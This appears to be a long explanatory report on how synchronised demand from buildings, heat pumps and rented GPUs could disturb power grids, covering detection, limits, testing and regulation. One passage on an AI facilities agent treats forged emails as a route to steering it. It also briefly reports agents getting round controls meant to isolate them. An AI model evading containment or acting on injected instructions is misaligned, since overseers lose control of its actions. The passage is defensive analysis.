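Computer scientists faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when governments wanted machines that could hold both secret and public information. One standard for these machines, noninterference, requires that nothing done by users with access to secrets affects what other users see. McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, showed that two parts can each meet this standard but fail to meet it when connected, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts. This is inconvenient because different teams build the parts of a large system. McCullough published a second paper, *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, in 1988.

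*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a device that combines a secret message with a second secret input and a random number, then publishes the result. The device also sends the random number out through a secret output. Anyone who sees only the published result learns nothing about the message, because any message could have produced it. But if someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, the device combines the message with the same random number twice, which cancels the number out, and the device publishes the original message.

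According to the chapter, feedback causes the trouble in this example and most low-level failures of this kind. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference holds when the parts are connected without feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a family of security standards generally held when one system fed the next, but often failed when the output was fed back. McCullough had proposed a replacement standard, called restrictiveness, which holds with or without feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld later showed, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, that a condition enforced by several practical programming tools can fail when two programs that satisfy it run side by side.

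These theorems are about secrecy and don't establish anything about electrical power. The building case is worse in one respect, because demand adds up across sites even without feedback. Feedback can then enlarge the disturbance, for example when a loss of demand raises the voltage, which disconnects more sites.

Permissions have the same weakness. Gong and Qian give an example in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*. Alice supervises Bob and may read his files, but Bob may not read hers. A corporation then buys their organisation. The corporation's vice president, Charles, gets access to Alice's files, and his secretary, Diana, already has access to Charles's files. If someone lets Bob use Diana's filing cabinet, he can reach Alice's files through Diana and Charles, although each permission looked reasonable to whoever granted it.

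Gong and Qian proved that the work of checking a fully known set of links for such violations grows at most with the cube of the number of people and files. For 10,000 of them, that means around a trillion basic steps, which a computer can do in minutes. Choosing the largest safe set of links is much harder. It is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. A defender with a complete map of the links can therefore test a proposed connection, but shouldn't expect software to find the best possible arrangement. A complete map is hard to get because no company holds all the permissions.

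### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A monitoring team could look for harmful sequences directly, by joining up records from several systems and flagging suspicious ones. Suppose the systems produce ten million sequences a day, of which one is harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful sequences and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

false alarms = 9,999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day

genuine alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 a day

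An alarm has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being genuine. At five minutes each, examining the day's alarms would take 833 hours, which is full-time work for 104 analysts on eight-hour shifts, so a real team would probably stop reading them.

One harmful sequence a day is a high estimate, given that no public record shows anyone using buildings to disturb a grid. If there were one a year, the same detector would raise 3.65 million false alarms for each one. Without real cases to test on, the 99% figure would have to come from simulated attacks, and a detector tends to do well on the attacks its designers thought of.

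A second check can help a great deal. This table assumes that every check has the same error rates and that the team investigates only sequences flagged by all of them:

| Checks that must agree | Harmful sequences caught | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| Two, independent | 98% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Three, independent | 97% | 0.01 | 99 in 100 |
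| Two, with 30% of the first check's false alarms repeated by the second | About 98% | 3,000 | 1 in 3,100 |

The last row is closer to what happens in practice. The number of false alarms from two checks, A and B, is

harmless sequences × P(A flags) × P(B flags | A flags)

and the last term equals 0.1% only if the checks are independent. Suppose A looks for buildings that heat unusually early and B looks for control platforms that send unusually many commands. They use different records, but both will go off on the first freezing morning of the winter. Two detectors that learned what is normal from the same mild year will share its gaps as well. The same is true of two products that take their timestamps from one faulty clock.

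A team can test whether the two checks are independent by running both on a long period of ordinary operation, including cold spells and public holidays, and counting how often they flag the same sequence. If they are independent, there should be about ten such cases a day in this example. A team that finds 3,000 will gain little from the second check. Requiring both checks to agree also lets an intruder avoid the alarm by getting past either one.

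Another way to reduce false alarms is to monitor fewer things. The harm depends on total demand, so a team could check each large platform's total once a minute instead of classifying every sequence. The British government expects 11 companies to control 300 MW or more. Checking them all would produce 15,840 readings a day, and wrongly flagging 0.1% of those would give about 16 false alarms, which is manageable. But this method would miss an increase spread across 50 smaller platforms, and on its own it wouldn't show whether a forged price or a cold snap had caused a rise in demand.

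### A cloud customer on a simulated local grid

Harmful use of rented computing is hard for any detector to catch because the customer doesn't have to break into anything. Cloud companies rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and a GPU's power draw rises and falls with its workload. The cloud company can check that the customer has paid, has stayed within a quota and is running a permitted kind of program. A customer can pass all these checks and still disturb the electricity supply.

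In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) simulated a local power system with 1 MW of demand, about a quarter of it from GPUs and the rest from background loads such as household appliances. In the worst case, one customer controlled 1,000 GPUs, and solar panels and similar sources supplied 90% of the power. Harmonic distortion, which measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave, reached 46.8%, compared with 13% in the guideline the paper cites. The damping ratio fell to −0.27. A negative ratio means that oscillations grow, so the system was unstable. With 200 GPUs, the ratio was 0.46 and oscillations died away quickly.

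The share of solar-type sources affected distortion less than the main result suggests. Even when these sources made up only 10% of supply, 1,000 GPUs produced distortion of 19.6%.

Several assumptions inflate these results. All 1,000 GPUs changed their demand in unison, with no delays or differences between devices. Ji and colleagues describe perfect alignment across real GPUs as a challenge, and they found that small timing errors weaken the effect. Their printed formula for the GPUs' combined demand also swings between −150 and 250 kW. GPUs can't feed power back into the grid, so either the formula contains a mistake or the simulation exaggerates the swing. Either way, 46.8% is an upper limit for an artificial case and doesn't predict the effect in a real data centre.

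A data centre also has several layers of power equipment between its chips and the grid, which smooth out very fast changes. Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rented Oscillations* that the facility largely absorbs the kind of disturbance in *Bit2Watt*, which limits how far the disturbance spreads beyond the local system.

Ji and colleagues' own bench test partly supports the objection. They connected six GPUs to a small laboratory grid with a total demand of about 8 kW. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation, but the battery back-up unit turned part of the rest into slower distortion that reached the supply. Fluctuation inside that unit rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. A test with six GPUs and one small back-up unit is weak evidence about how a large facility would behave.

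*Bit2Watt* also reports that, in a model of the European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2% of demand led to the loss of about 81% of demand. That disturbance is thousands of times the size of the 1 MW system in the main simulation. The result shows how a grid model responds to a very large disturbance, but it doesn't show that a cloud customer could cause one.

Ji and colleagues found that ordinary monitoring in data centres averages power over time, which smooths away most of the evidence of a disturbance, so a data centre may have years of power records without the measurements it needs to detect one. The researchers trained a simple statistical detector on four sets of measurements. Detection was limited with routine power readings, and disturbances hidden in ordinary AI training were harder to find than those from a purpose-built program. Dedicated physical sensors on the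 power line gave much better results.

### Similar swings with no attacker

Alexakis and colleagues studied slower swings in power demand, which pass through a facility's power equipment more easily. Training an AI model alternates between calculating, when the chips draw a lot of power, and waiting for data, when they draw less. In a well-optimised job, the waiting almost disappears and demand is nearly constant. In a badly optimised job, demand rises and falls in a regular pattern, and many such jobs running in step can make the whole building's demand rise and fall too.

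They first tested whether anyone outside a facility could measure coordinated changes in its computing demand. With the institution's permission, they made several processors on one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers raise and lower their power demand together. A laboratory about a kilometre away, on the same substation, recorded a matching voltage change of 0.2 volts, which is harmless and around a thousandth of ordinary mains voltage. The test used only a small part of the machine, which also has batteries and flywheels to steady its supply. The test shows that coordinated computing can be observed outside the building, but not that it can damage a grid.

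Their facility model addresses the question of intent more directly. It compares three data centres with the same average demand:

| Mix of AI training | Swing in facility demand, from lowest to highest, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| One job takes all the training demand | 58% |
| Many small, unrelated jobs | 12% |
| Three large, unrelated jobs take 40% of facility demand, and small ones take the rest | 29% |

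The three jobs in the last data centre are not coordinated, but their peaks occasionally coincide, drift apart and coincide again. The power demand of many independent jobs averages out, as it does for independent households, but three jobs are too few for that.

Alexakis and colleagues call this last mix the most representative of a real facility that rents to many customers, but they give no measurements from one to support this. They also treat all computing other than training as practically constant. Their model is good evidence that large swings can occur in ordinary operation, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

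Timing alone can make the difference between ordinary operation and a harmful chain. Another run of the model used the same jobs, with the same average power and background noise, and changed only when some of the jobs started. Demand was fairly flat when the starts were staggered, but swung more than in the 29% case when they were aligned. A detector that examined each job separately would get the same readings both times.

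The grid simulation placed a data centre with average demand of 420 MW on a standard test network with 16 generators. The generators have controllers that damp oscillations, but their output is limited. Large swings drove the controllers to their limits, which made the oscillation stronger. At worst, the most exposed generator responded about nine times as strongly as a simpler calculation had predicted. The extra response disappeared when the team removed the limits, which is fairly convincing evidence that the limits caused it.

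The oscillation stayed bounded, and the simulation did not end in a blackout. Alexakis and colleagues had also reduced one generator's inertia to 70% of its normal value to expose the effect. In the unaltered network, the controllers reached their limits too, but only at larger swings. A calculation that assumes small disturbances can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a large one.

### Measuring one workload's contribution

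If each job looks harmless, a detector has to ask how it combines with the others. Alexakis and colleagues compare the facility's variation with and without each workload. Let p be one workload's demand at a given moment minus its own average, and q the same for all the other workloads combined. The workload's contribution is

Σ(p + q)² − Σq² = Σp² + 2Σpq

where Σ adds up the moments in the period being examined. The first term on the right, Σp², is the workload's own variation. The second, 2Σpq, is its interaction with the rest of the facility. It is positive when the workload rises and falls with the others and negative when it moves against them.

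For example, suppose a workload's demand is 1 MW above its average at one moment and 1 MW below it at the next:

| The other workloads combined | Own variation | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 MW above average, then 3 MW below | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 MW below average, then 3 MW above | 2 | −12 | −10 |

The workload does the same thing in every row. In the last row it makes the facility steadier, and stopping it would make matters worse.

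A check confined to one workload can't measure how that workload interacts with others. If N identical workloads move together, each one's own variation is 1/(2N − 1) of its contribution to the total variation. With 10,000 workloads, that is about 0.005%, and the other 99.995% is interaction. The same arithmetic would apply to 10,000 heat pumps on one control platform. When many workloads move together, their contributions add up to almost twice the total variation, so the method can rank workloads but can't divide responsibility into shares.

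Alexakis and colleagues tested the ranking on a modelled facility with 5,040 computers of 50 kW each. Three large jobs running on 3,455 of the computers caused the swing. The method ranked all 3,455 above every computer that was running something else, so it did not wrongly identify any of the others as a cause.

The method scored perfectly, but the test was fairly easy. The responsible computers made up 69% of the total, whereas in the false-alarm example only one sequence in ten million is harmful. All the computers within a job moved in lockstep, and the data came from the same kind of model the team used to design the method. The test also began with a swing already under way. It therefore shows that the method can find the sources of a known disturbance, but not how often it would raise false alarms in a data centre on an ordinary day.

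Alexakis and colleagues say that the ranking attributes the effect to workloads but does not reveal intent. Three research groups with inefficient software could produce the same list as one person intending harm. They leave the judgement to the data centre's policies and suggest that customers be required to declare in advance that they intend to train a model. The company could then look for undeclared jobs by comparing each customer's power use with the pattern that training produces. A careful attacker would declare the training, but the company would at least know which jobs it might have to slow down.

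Evidence of intent has to come from sources other than power measurements, such as payment details, account histories or messages. Rental quotas are a good place to start. A quota is another local check that limits each customer's share of the facility, and it fails if one person rents under several names. If the workloads at the top of the ranking belong to accounts that opened in the same week and share a payment method, the data centre has a reason to investigate.

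### Removing the swing by rescheduling

Alexakis and colleagues' remedy can be applied without knowing the cause. Software slows some jobs slightly by extending the periods when they are already waiting, so that all the jobs keep a compatible rhythm. It then delays each job so that its peaks fall in the others' troughs. It chooses the delays one job at a time and repeats this until further changes bring little improvement.

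In the facility model, this reduced the typical swing caused by 100 deliberately aligned jobs from 30.7 to 4.6 MW. For the three large, unrelated jobs, it reduced the swing only from 26.6 to 17.3 MW, because a few big blocks are harder to fit together than many small ones. The timing of real jobs also drifts, but the method kept its full effect with irregularities of up to 3% and still removed 40 to 50% of the variation's energy with irregularities of 10%.

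The team then tried it with real computers connected to a simulated national grid. Twenty laboratory machines, drawing about 9 kW in total, represented a data centre with an average demand of 1 GW. All 20 acted for the attacker. The software detected the swing in demand within its first cycle, and rescheduling cut the typical swing from 199 to 31 MW. The oscillation in a nearby generator's frequency fell from 0.067 to 0.020 Hz.

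Those results involve scaling 9 kW up to 1 GW, a factor of more than 100,000, and it is much easier to keep 20 machines in step, or to put them out of step again, than tens of thousands. Even without rescheduling, the frequency oscillation was smaller than the 0.2 Hz range that NESO aims for in Britain. The concern is a long-lasting oscillation that pushes generators' controllers to their limits, unlike the sudden drop in the heating example.

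Rescheduling causes little disruption for a security measure. When the team coordinated two simulated data centres, one job ran 6% slower and the sites together kept 96.8% of their computing output. Building operators could similarly stagger heat pumps, although heating a cold building can't be delayed for as long as a computing job can. However, software that can stagger thousands of jobs could also synchronise them, so it needs at least as much protection as the workloads it manages.

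### What the grid operator can detect

A data centre's operator can rank its own customers but has no information about the building next door. The grid operator measures the combined effect of all customers on frequency, voltage and power flows, but can't separate one customer's effect from another's.

Research on load-altering attacks distinguishes a single large step in demand from repeated changes, and the two look different in the grid's measurements. A step causes a sudden slope in frequency, and the operator can estimate the step's size from that slope after ruling out a failed power station or cable. Maksud and Lakshminarayana found that the slope, unlike the lowest frequency reached, depends heavily on where the extra demand is. Comparing slopes from several places might therefore help an operator narrow down where the demand was added, although their study didn't test this.

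Repeated changes are easier to misread. Sustained oscillations usually mean there is a problem in the network itself, such as too little damping. Alexakis and colleagues point out that an oscillation imposed by a customer's demand looks much the same in the measurements, even though the network would settle if the demand steadied. Engineers who assume the usual cause could spend hours adjusting generators while the customer's demand continues to drive the oscillation.

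| | Data centre or control platform | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Power or commands for each customer or device | Frequency, voltage and power flows for everyone together |
| Can establish | Which customers move together | That there is an imbalance, its rough size and perhaps its area |
| Is likely to miss | Demand on other platforms, and the condition of the grid | Small or gradual changes, and who caused a large one |
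| Typical false alarm | A cold morning, or several large but innocent jobs | A power station failure mistaken for a change in demand |

Gradual changes are hard to detect from grid frequency. If 500 MW of heating comes on over ten minutes, frequency barely moves, yet the operator may have used up reserve that it needs later in the evening. A platform's command log would clearly show the increase. Using both sources comes closer to the independent checks in the table of false alarms, because a mistake in a command log doesn't alter grid frequency. Weather still affects both, so demand should be compared with what is expected on a day that cold.

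A grid-side alarm also has an advantage over the sequence detector because it can be correct even when nobody meant any harm. If frequency is outside its limits, customers are at risk whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or a popular tariff.

### When to act without knowing the intent

On the example grid, a jump in demand equal to Britain's secured loss would take frequency to its limit in under two seconds if nothing responded. Nobody can establish intent in that time. The July 2024 loss of data-centre demand came from ordinary protective settings, not an attacker, so a response that depended on evidence of an attack would never have begun.

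Whether to act should depend on what happens if the disturbance continues and on what the response costs. Call the chance that it will cause serious harm P, the cost of that harm H and the cost of the response C. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worth making when

P × H > C

Intent isn't in the formula, though it can affect P, since a person may try again after a fault has gone away.

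Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying the heating in one group of buildings for ten minutes costs £1,000 in discomfort and lost savings, and that the power cut it might prevent would cost £10 million. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile if the chance that it is genuine is above 1 in 10,000. An alarm from the single detector has about that chance, and responding to all 10,000 alarms a day would cost £10 million, as much as the power cut. An alarm confirmed by a second, independent check has a 1 in 11 chance of being genuine, and responding to all of those would cost about £11,000 a day. Better detection can therefore change the decision even though most confirmed alarms are still false.

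Some responses pass this test easily. A platform can delay a batch of heat pumps, spread out their start times, slow a computing job by a few per cent or save its logs before they are overwritten. If the alarm is false, the customer loses little and the platform can reverse the action. Closing an account, cutting off a customer's power entirely or publicly blaming someone does more harm and is hard to undo. These steps should wait for evidence of who did what and why, unless the grid is in immediate danger and nothing milder will work.

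The strongest argument against quick automatic action is that the response can itself be a synchronised change. A platform that pauses 10,000 buildings at once cuts demand on the grid by up to 500 MW, and demand rebounds when it releases them. An intruder who knew this could try to set off the alarm instead of sending commands to the buildings directly. The platform therefore has to size any automatic response to the measured disturbance and introduce it in stages, and it should monitor the total change in demand that the response causes.

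## Placing limits, testing them and deciding who must keep them

Unlike an automatic response, which starts only after an alarm, a permanent limit applies to every command, including those nobody finds suspicious. In the building example, the limit could be in the heat pump, on the control platform, in the AI agent's permissions or on the grid.

### Limits in the device

The simplest limit is a random delay. Suppose 10,000 buildings receive the same signal to start heating at 50 kW each. If every heat pump waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the expected extra demand after t minutes is

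500 MW × t / 10

| Time after the signal | Everyone acts at once | Random delay of up to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 MW | 8 MW |
| 1 minute | 500 MW | 50 MW |
| 5 minutes | 500 MW | 250 MW |
| 10 minutes | 500 MW | 500 MW |

Demand now climbs by 50 MW a minute instead of jumping by 500 MW at once, and reserve can follow that climb while power stations raise their output. About 1,000 buildings start each minute, and chance typically shifts that number by only 30, or 1.5 MW.

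The delay slows the rise but does not reduce its final size. If the grid has only 400 MW to spare, it still runs short after eight minutes, although the operator has had that time to find more. A local transformer that is too small for the total will be overloaded however long the delay is.

The same delay also slows helpful demand response. If a power station fails and an aggregator asks the 10,000 buildings to switch off, demand will have fallen by only 8 MW after ten seconds, as the table shows. By then, frequency could have passed its limit.

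British law already requires random delays for private car chargers. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) set a default delay of up to 600 seconds whenever a charger starts or changes its rate. The delay doesn't operate while the charger provides a "response" service to the grid, so fast demand response remains possible. Owners can also cancel the delay. If a fifth of the owners in a 500 MW fleet did so, 100 MW of load would change at once and the delay would spread out only the other 400 MW.

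Chargers must also be able to delay by up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over the network. A longer delay could be useful when the grid is under strain, but anyone with access to that setting could also shorten the delay. The account that sends charging commands should therefore not be able to change it.

With a limit on the rate of change, each heat pump instead starts immediately but takes ten minutes to reach full power, so 10,000 of them again add 50 MW a minute. Every building gets some heat straight away. Equipment that can only be on or off can't increase its power gradually, so it has to use a random delay.

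Lakshminarayana and colleagues criticise using one fixed value for such limits, because the danger varies with the place, the time of day and whether the change repeats. They also suggest that appliances could measure grid frequency themselves and use less power when it falls. This does not rely on messages from a platform, so it can keep working after someone has taken the platform over. It makes the occupants somewhat less comfortable, and it can cause a new swing if every appliance returns to normal at the same time.

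Each device also needs a safe default for when it loses its connection. The charge point regulations require a charger to still be able to charge a car when offline. A heat pump could fall back on its own thermostat, though it would miss some cheap hours. These defaults keep the devices useful to occupants, but if the platform fails, thousands of devices may switch to the same default together. In a hypothetical case from DESNZ, malware disables the control systems of a company managing 500 MW, and demand drops suddenly. A better default would keep each device on its last valid schedule for a while, then switch it to the fallback at a random time.

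### Limits on the control platform

A building can check only its own 50 kW. The platform can add up all its sites and refuse to change the total too quickly. If D(t) is the platform's total demand at time t, the rule might be

|D(t) − D(t − 1 minute)| ≤ 50 MW

The vertical bars mean that the rule covers drops as well as rises. It applies whatever the cause, whether a stolen password, a faulty update, a false price or non-malicious herding. To apply it, the platform needs more frequent readings than half-hourly meters provide. British car chargers must already be able to measure their power every second and report it over the network.

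Limits on how much power companies can move at once would restrict fast grid services. Suppose the grid operator capped the combined movement of the 11 large companies that DESNZ expects to regulate at half of Britain's secured loss. An equal split would allow each company 60 MW, so none could deliver 200 MW of fast reserve. The operator could allow more for a contracted service, but only in the direction needed.

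A cap fails if the intruder's account can raise it, so it should be on a separate system with its own login. The cap also can't limit other companies' platforms, or heat pumps whose own thermostats switch them on after a cold spell.

With separate approval, the platform might hold any command that moves more than 20 MW until a second employee agrees. The threshold has to apply to the total over an hour, so that a series of small commands counts as one large one. The request has to show the total megawatts, the start time and where the instruction came from. Approval delays the command by a few minutes and requires staff at night. It becomes a formality if the same person sees 50 sensible requests a day.

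Lakshminarayana and colleagues propose another check, which compares the grid operator's request with the commands that follow from it. If the operator asks for a 100 MW reduction and a platform issues commands for 300 MW, the check can block them. When an optimiser follows a tariff, there is no request to compare, but the platform can check the price against a second source and hold any schedule that relies on a price far from that source's. This doesn't help if both prices come from the same forecast, and it will occasionally make customers miss a price that really was low.

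### Limits on the AI agent

The facilities agent from the earlier example can command 60 MW through three vendors. The property company could give it a separate account with each vendor, each limited to changing the heating in ten offices at a time. The agent could then move at most 6 MW at once. If all 22 companies that received the forged message had done this, their first move would have been 132 MW instead of 1,320 MW.

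Starting offices in batches slows heating. With a new batch every ten minutes, the last offices start 90 minutes after the first and may miss a short period of cheap electricity. Limits can also be too tight for the system as a whole. In RAND's simulation, operators who could only make small changes were stable but performed far worse.

Each vendor has to enforce its own limit, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. In the Hugging Face incident, agents got round even the technical controls meant to isolate them. The agent shouldn't have permission to widen the comfort range, create accounts or extend its own access. It can use emails as information but should never treat them as authorization, so a real request from the aggregator would have to arrive through a channel that verifies the sender.

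Separate credentials give much less protection if the agent stores all three in one place, where a single theft exposes them. Narrow permissions also do little when many companies' agents act on the same genuine request at once. In that case, the batches help only if companies start them at different times.

### What the grid can absorb

Reserve and storage respond to an imbalance whatever caused it, including one that every other limit failed to stop. But they are an expensive substitute for other limits such as a random delay, which is mostly software. Based on Maksud and Lakshminarayana's model, protecting against another 500 MW of synchronised heating would take roughly 500 MW of batteries.

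Reserve fails when the operator is already using it, or when a battery runs out before power stations can take over. That leaves load shedding, which can't correct a surplus of power and mostly cuts off customers who had nothing to do with the disturbance.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues raise the possibility of a secure back-up channel for overriding large loads when an outage is imminent. They note that the channel would add a risk, since it would be another way to command thousands of devices.

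If one administrator account can shorten the random delays, raise the platform's cap and approve large commands, an attacker who takes over that account can defeat all three limits. An assessor should count two limits as separate only if no single account can remove both, and should apply the same test to workload rescheduling in data centres, the remedy discussed earlier.

### Testing the limits

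A platform can test a random delay of up to ten minutes with only 4.2 MW of load, by sending a start signal to 600 car chargers of 7 kW each with cars waiting. About 60 should start in the first minute, typically give or take seven. If 120 start in that minute, something is wrong with the delay.

Testing the effect on the grid is harder. In a joint simulation, building models calculate each building's power demand, and a grid model adds up the demand and calculates frequency and voltage. Those values go back to the building models, whose protective settings may change demand again, and the cycle repeats. The two kinds of model run at very different speeds, because a room warms over minutes while frequency can fall within a second. Lakshminarayana and colleagues suggest simulating only the fastest equipment in fine detail to save computing time.

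Researchers at West Virginia University linked four modelled batteries to a simulated local network with 123 connection points in their laboratory. Changing the battery settings pushed voltages outside their limits. Studying a national disturbance would take several thousand devices, and the researchers knew of no real-world experiment that had reproduced a load-altering attack.

Other laboratories connect real equipment to a simulated grid. This can reveal behaviour that a manual leaves out, such as a controller restarting whenever the voltage dips. The weakness of these tests is their small scale. In the data-centre test described earlier, 20 machines represented a 1 GW site.

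An exercise tests the staff of platforms, suppliers and network companies. The grid operator announces an imaginary disturbance, and they have to find the cause and contain it.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Joint simulation | Thousands of buildings, rare combinations of events, rebound | Behaviour that nobody put into the model |
| Real equipment on a simulated grid | Actual delays, clock errors and protective settings | The variety of a national fleet |
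| Exercise across companies | Who calls whom, who has authority to act, and how long it takes | Physical effects, and companies that stay away |

None of these tests covers every owner. A simulation of the whole fleet would need settings from every manufacturer, which are commercial secrets. A laboratory can afford to test only a few models of heat pump. An exercise includes only the companies that agree to take part, and the firm that publishes the tariff may not know it is part of the chain.

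A reviewer can judge a company's work with a few questions:

- Does the map give a total in megawatts for every platform, contractor and data source, and mark the unknown ones?
- Does the harm estimate cover the grid's worst hour, a sudden drop as well as a rise, and the rebound afterwards?
- Which account can change each limit, and can the same account send commands?
- Has anyone tested the limits on real devices, including a lost connection and the release of a large group?
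- What happens to the limits while the devices are providing a fast grid service?
- Has the company rehearsed with the grid operator and with its own suppliers?
- Which parts of the chain has nobody tested, and who owns them?

An assessment that answers the last question with "none" is probably incomplete.

### British rules on devices and load controllers

Britain is extending its charger rules to other equipment. The *Consultation draft Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would require a randomised delay in all the appliances they cover, including electric heating. BEAMA, a manufacturers' trade association, opposes delays for home heating and wants them for chargers only where there is a genuine risk of herding. Its objection to delaying heating has some force because customers notice a cold room sooner than a late charge, but heating is also the load most likely to start everywhere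 at once on a cold morning.

Two further sets of rules, neither fully in force, apply to the companies that control the devices. In June 2026 DESNZ confirmed that load controllers had no legal cyber-security duties and relied largely on industry codes of practice.

Companies that control domestic-scale appliances, or sell such control to households and small businesses, will need a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator. Applications open in March 2027 and the licence becomes compulsory in March 2028, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). If Ofgem can't decide on an application in time, the company will receive the licence automatically. Licensed companies then have 18 months to show that they meet the cyber-security requirements.

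The licence condition most relevant to cross-system chains is the "load control check". It requires a company to use trusted, validated data, look for irregularities, and consider what its commands could do to the wider electricity system. Of the 25 organisations that responded on this point, 14 agreed with the wording and six disagreed. Some objected that they can't foresee effects that depend on other companies or on the state of the network. DESNZ replied that the duty covers foreseeable risks and reasonable steps, and promised guidance.

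The other set is the planned 300 MW rule for essential services. A Bill before Parliament would bring companies above that threshold under Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. DESNZ's June consultation is inconsistent about timing. In one passage DESNZ expects the law to be in force around autumn 2027, and in another it expects the full regime in 2028 at the earliest. Companies would have until the end of 2029 to meet the security profile designed for them.

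The threshold counts the maximum rated power of every relevant appliance under a company's control, in homes, offices or factories. This overstates how much demand could shift, but a company can't avoid the threshold by arguing that half of its heat pumps are usually idle. The list covers electric cars and chargers, electric heating, batteries and virtual power plants, which are networks of small resources that software runs as one. Equipment that only cools isn't on the list, though some of it might count as part of a virtual power plant.

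DESNZ used STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, to help design the profile, but concentrated on household devices, so large office systems received less attention. The profile assesses outcomes such as access control, monitoring and recovery. DESNZ considers it too sensitive to publish and sends copies on request, so readers of the public documents can't tell whether it covers megawatts per minute.

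### How the building case fares in Britain

The planned exemptions matter more than the headline threshold. In an August 2026 notice, DESNZ proposed to exempt companies from the licence if they sell control services only to larger businesses. Small businesses would stay protected, meaning those that either use no more than 200,000 kWh of electricity a year or have fewer than 50 employees and limited finances. DESNZ reasons that larger customers can protect their own interests in a contract. A contract may protect the customer's money, but it doesn't protect the grid.

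DESNZ also proposed an exemption for control that only benefits the consumer. It would apply if none of the companies involved trades in wholesale markets, provides services to network operators, or has a contract with someone who does either using the same devices. An independent optimiser that follows a cheap tariff could qualify. An energy supplier running identical software would have the same effect on demand but would need a licence, because it trades electricity.

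| Case | Licence | 300 MW rule |
|---|---|---|
| Property company, 300 offices, 60 MW | Probably outside | Below the threshold |
| Independent optimiser vendor, 10,000 business sites, 500 MW | Probably outside | Covered |
| Heat-pump manufacturer optimising its own devices from its cloud, 500 MW | Exempt if only the consumer benefits | Outside if the optimisation is purely local |
| Five platforms of 290 MW that follow the same tariff, 1,450 MW in all | Depends on their customers and services | Each is below the threshold |
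| AI agent service used by 22 companies with 60 MW each | Unclear | Covered only if the service itself counts as controlling the load |
| Publisher of the tariff | Outside | Outside |

The 300 MW rule therefore usually covers many small sites under one platform, because it adds them together. It doesn't cover a manufacturer that runs its own devices from the cloud only to optimise them locally. It also doesn't cover several medium-sized platforms that act together, even though their combined total in the table exceeds Britain's secured loss of 1,320 MW.

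The AI agent service is harder to classify. DESNZ intends to include intermediaries that can adjust or process control signals and have a load controller's authority to do so, if they reach 300 MW themselves. A supplier whose model writes the commands might fit this description. But it could argue that each property company controls its own agent, which would mean there are 22 controllers with 60 MW each.

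DESNZ is considering a further exemption for the smallest controllers, with possible thresholds of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW. It expects an incident at one such company to be local and brief, though more serious if the devices are close together. A company at the 35 MW threshold could control about 10,500 heat pumps. Forty such companies on one rented platform would have 1,400 MW between them. The outcome would depend on whether the law treats the platform's owner as an active intermediary.

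### European and American rules

The EU's network code on cyber-security for electricity, adopted in 2024, can cover aggregators and demand-response companies. National authorities use an impact index to select those where a cyber-attack could seriously affect cross-border electricity flows. Selection depends on a company's combined effect, so a large platform with thousands of small sites could be selected. Five smaller platforms sharing one forecast could still be left out, because authorities assess each company separately.

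The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of connected products and to the remote services those products need to function. It has no megawatt threshold. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities, which should make it harder to take over a fleet of heat pumps. But if 10,000 secure heat pumps receive the same false price, they will all still respond to it.

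The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity or heating, among other services. An optimiser designed to cut a building's energy bill probably isn't a safety component, even if its combined effect across many buildings could disturb the grid, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same however many buildings use it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply.

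In the United States, NERC's mandatory cyber-security standards cover the high-voltage network and the organisations that run it. They generally don't cover local distribution or companies that only control heat pumps in other people's buildings. The standards include a 300 MW threshold, but it applies to systems that utilities use to disconnect customers automatically. In July 2026, federal regulators ordered standards for computing loads, but these deal with data centres, so they wouldn't close the gap for ordinary buildings.

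American, Australian, British and other cyber-security agencies published joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a task needs it, test and govern its use, keep human oversight, and make sure it can fail safely. This is good advice for the facilities agent, but it is voluntary and aimed mainly at owners of critical infrastructure, and a property company may not see itself as one.

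### Should control platforms count as critical infrastructure?

The case for regulation is that control over many devices is concentrated in a few platforms. 4E TCP's *Cybersecurity for Demand Flexible Appliances* (2024), a report for an international energy-efficiency programme, notes that one household device has negligible value to the grid, while a platform can control large numbers of them at once. Regulating a few platforms is also easier than inspecting millions of devices. DESNZ and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that voluntary measures were unlikely to give consistent protection.

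The British government's central estimate for bringing large load controllers under the NIS Regulations is a modest £40 million over ten years, within a range of £27 million to £64 million. This includes about £180,000 to £210,000 a year of extra security spending per company. If a national blackout cost £2 billion to £10 billion, as Centrii estimated, the rules would pay for themselves by reducing the chance of one blackout in that decade by between 0.4 and 2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the rules would achieve it.

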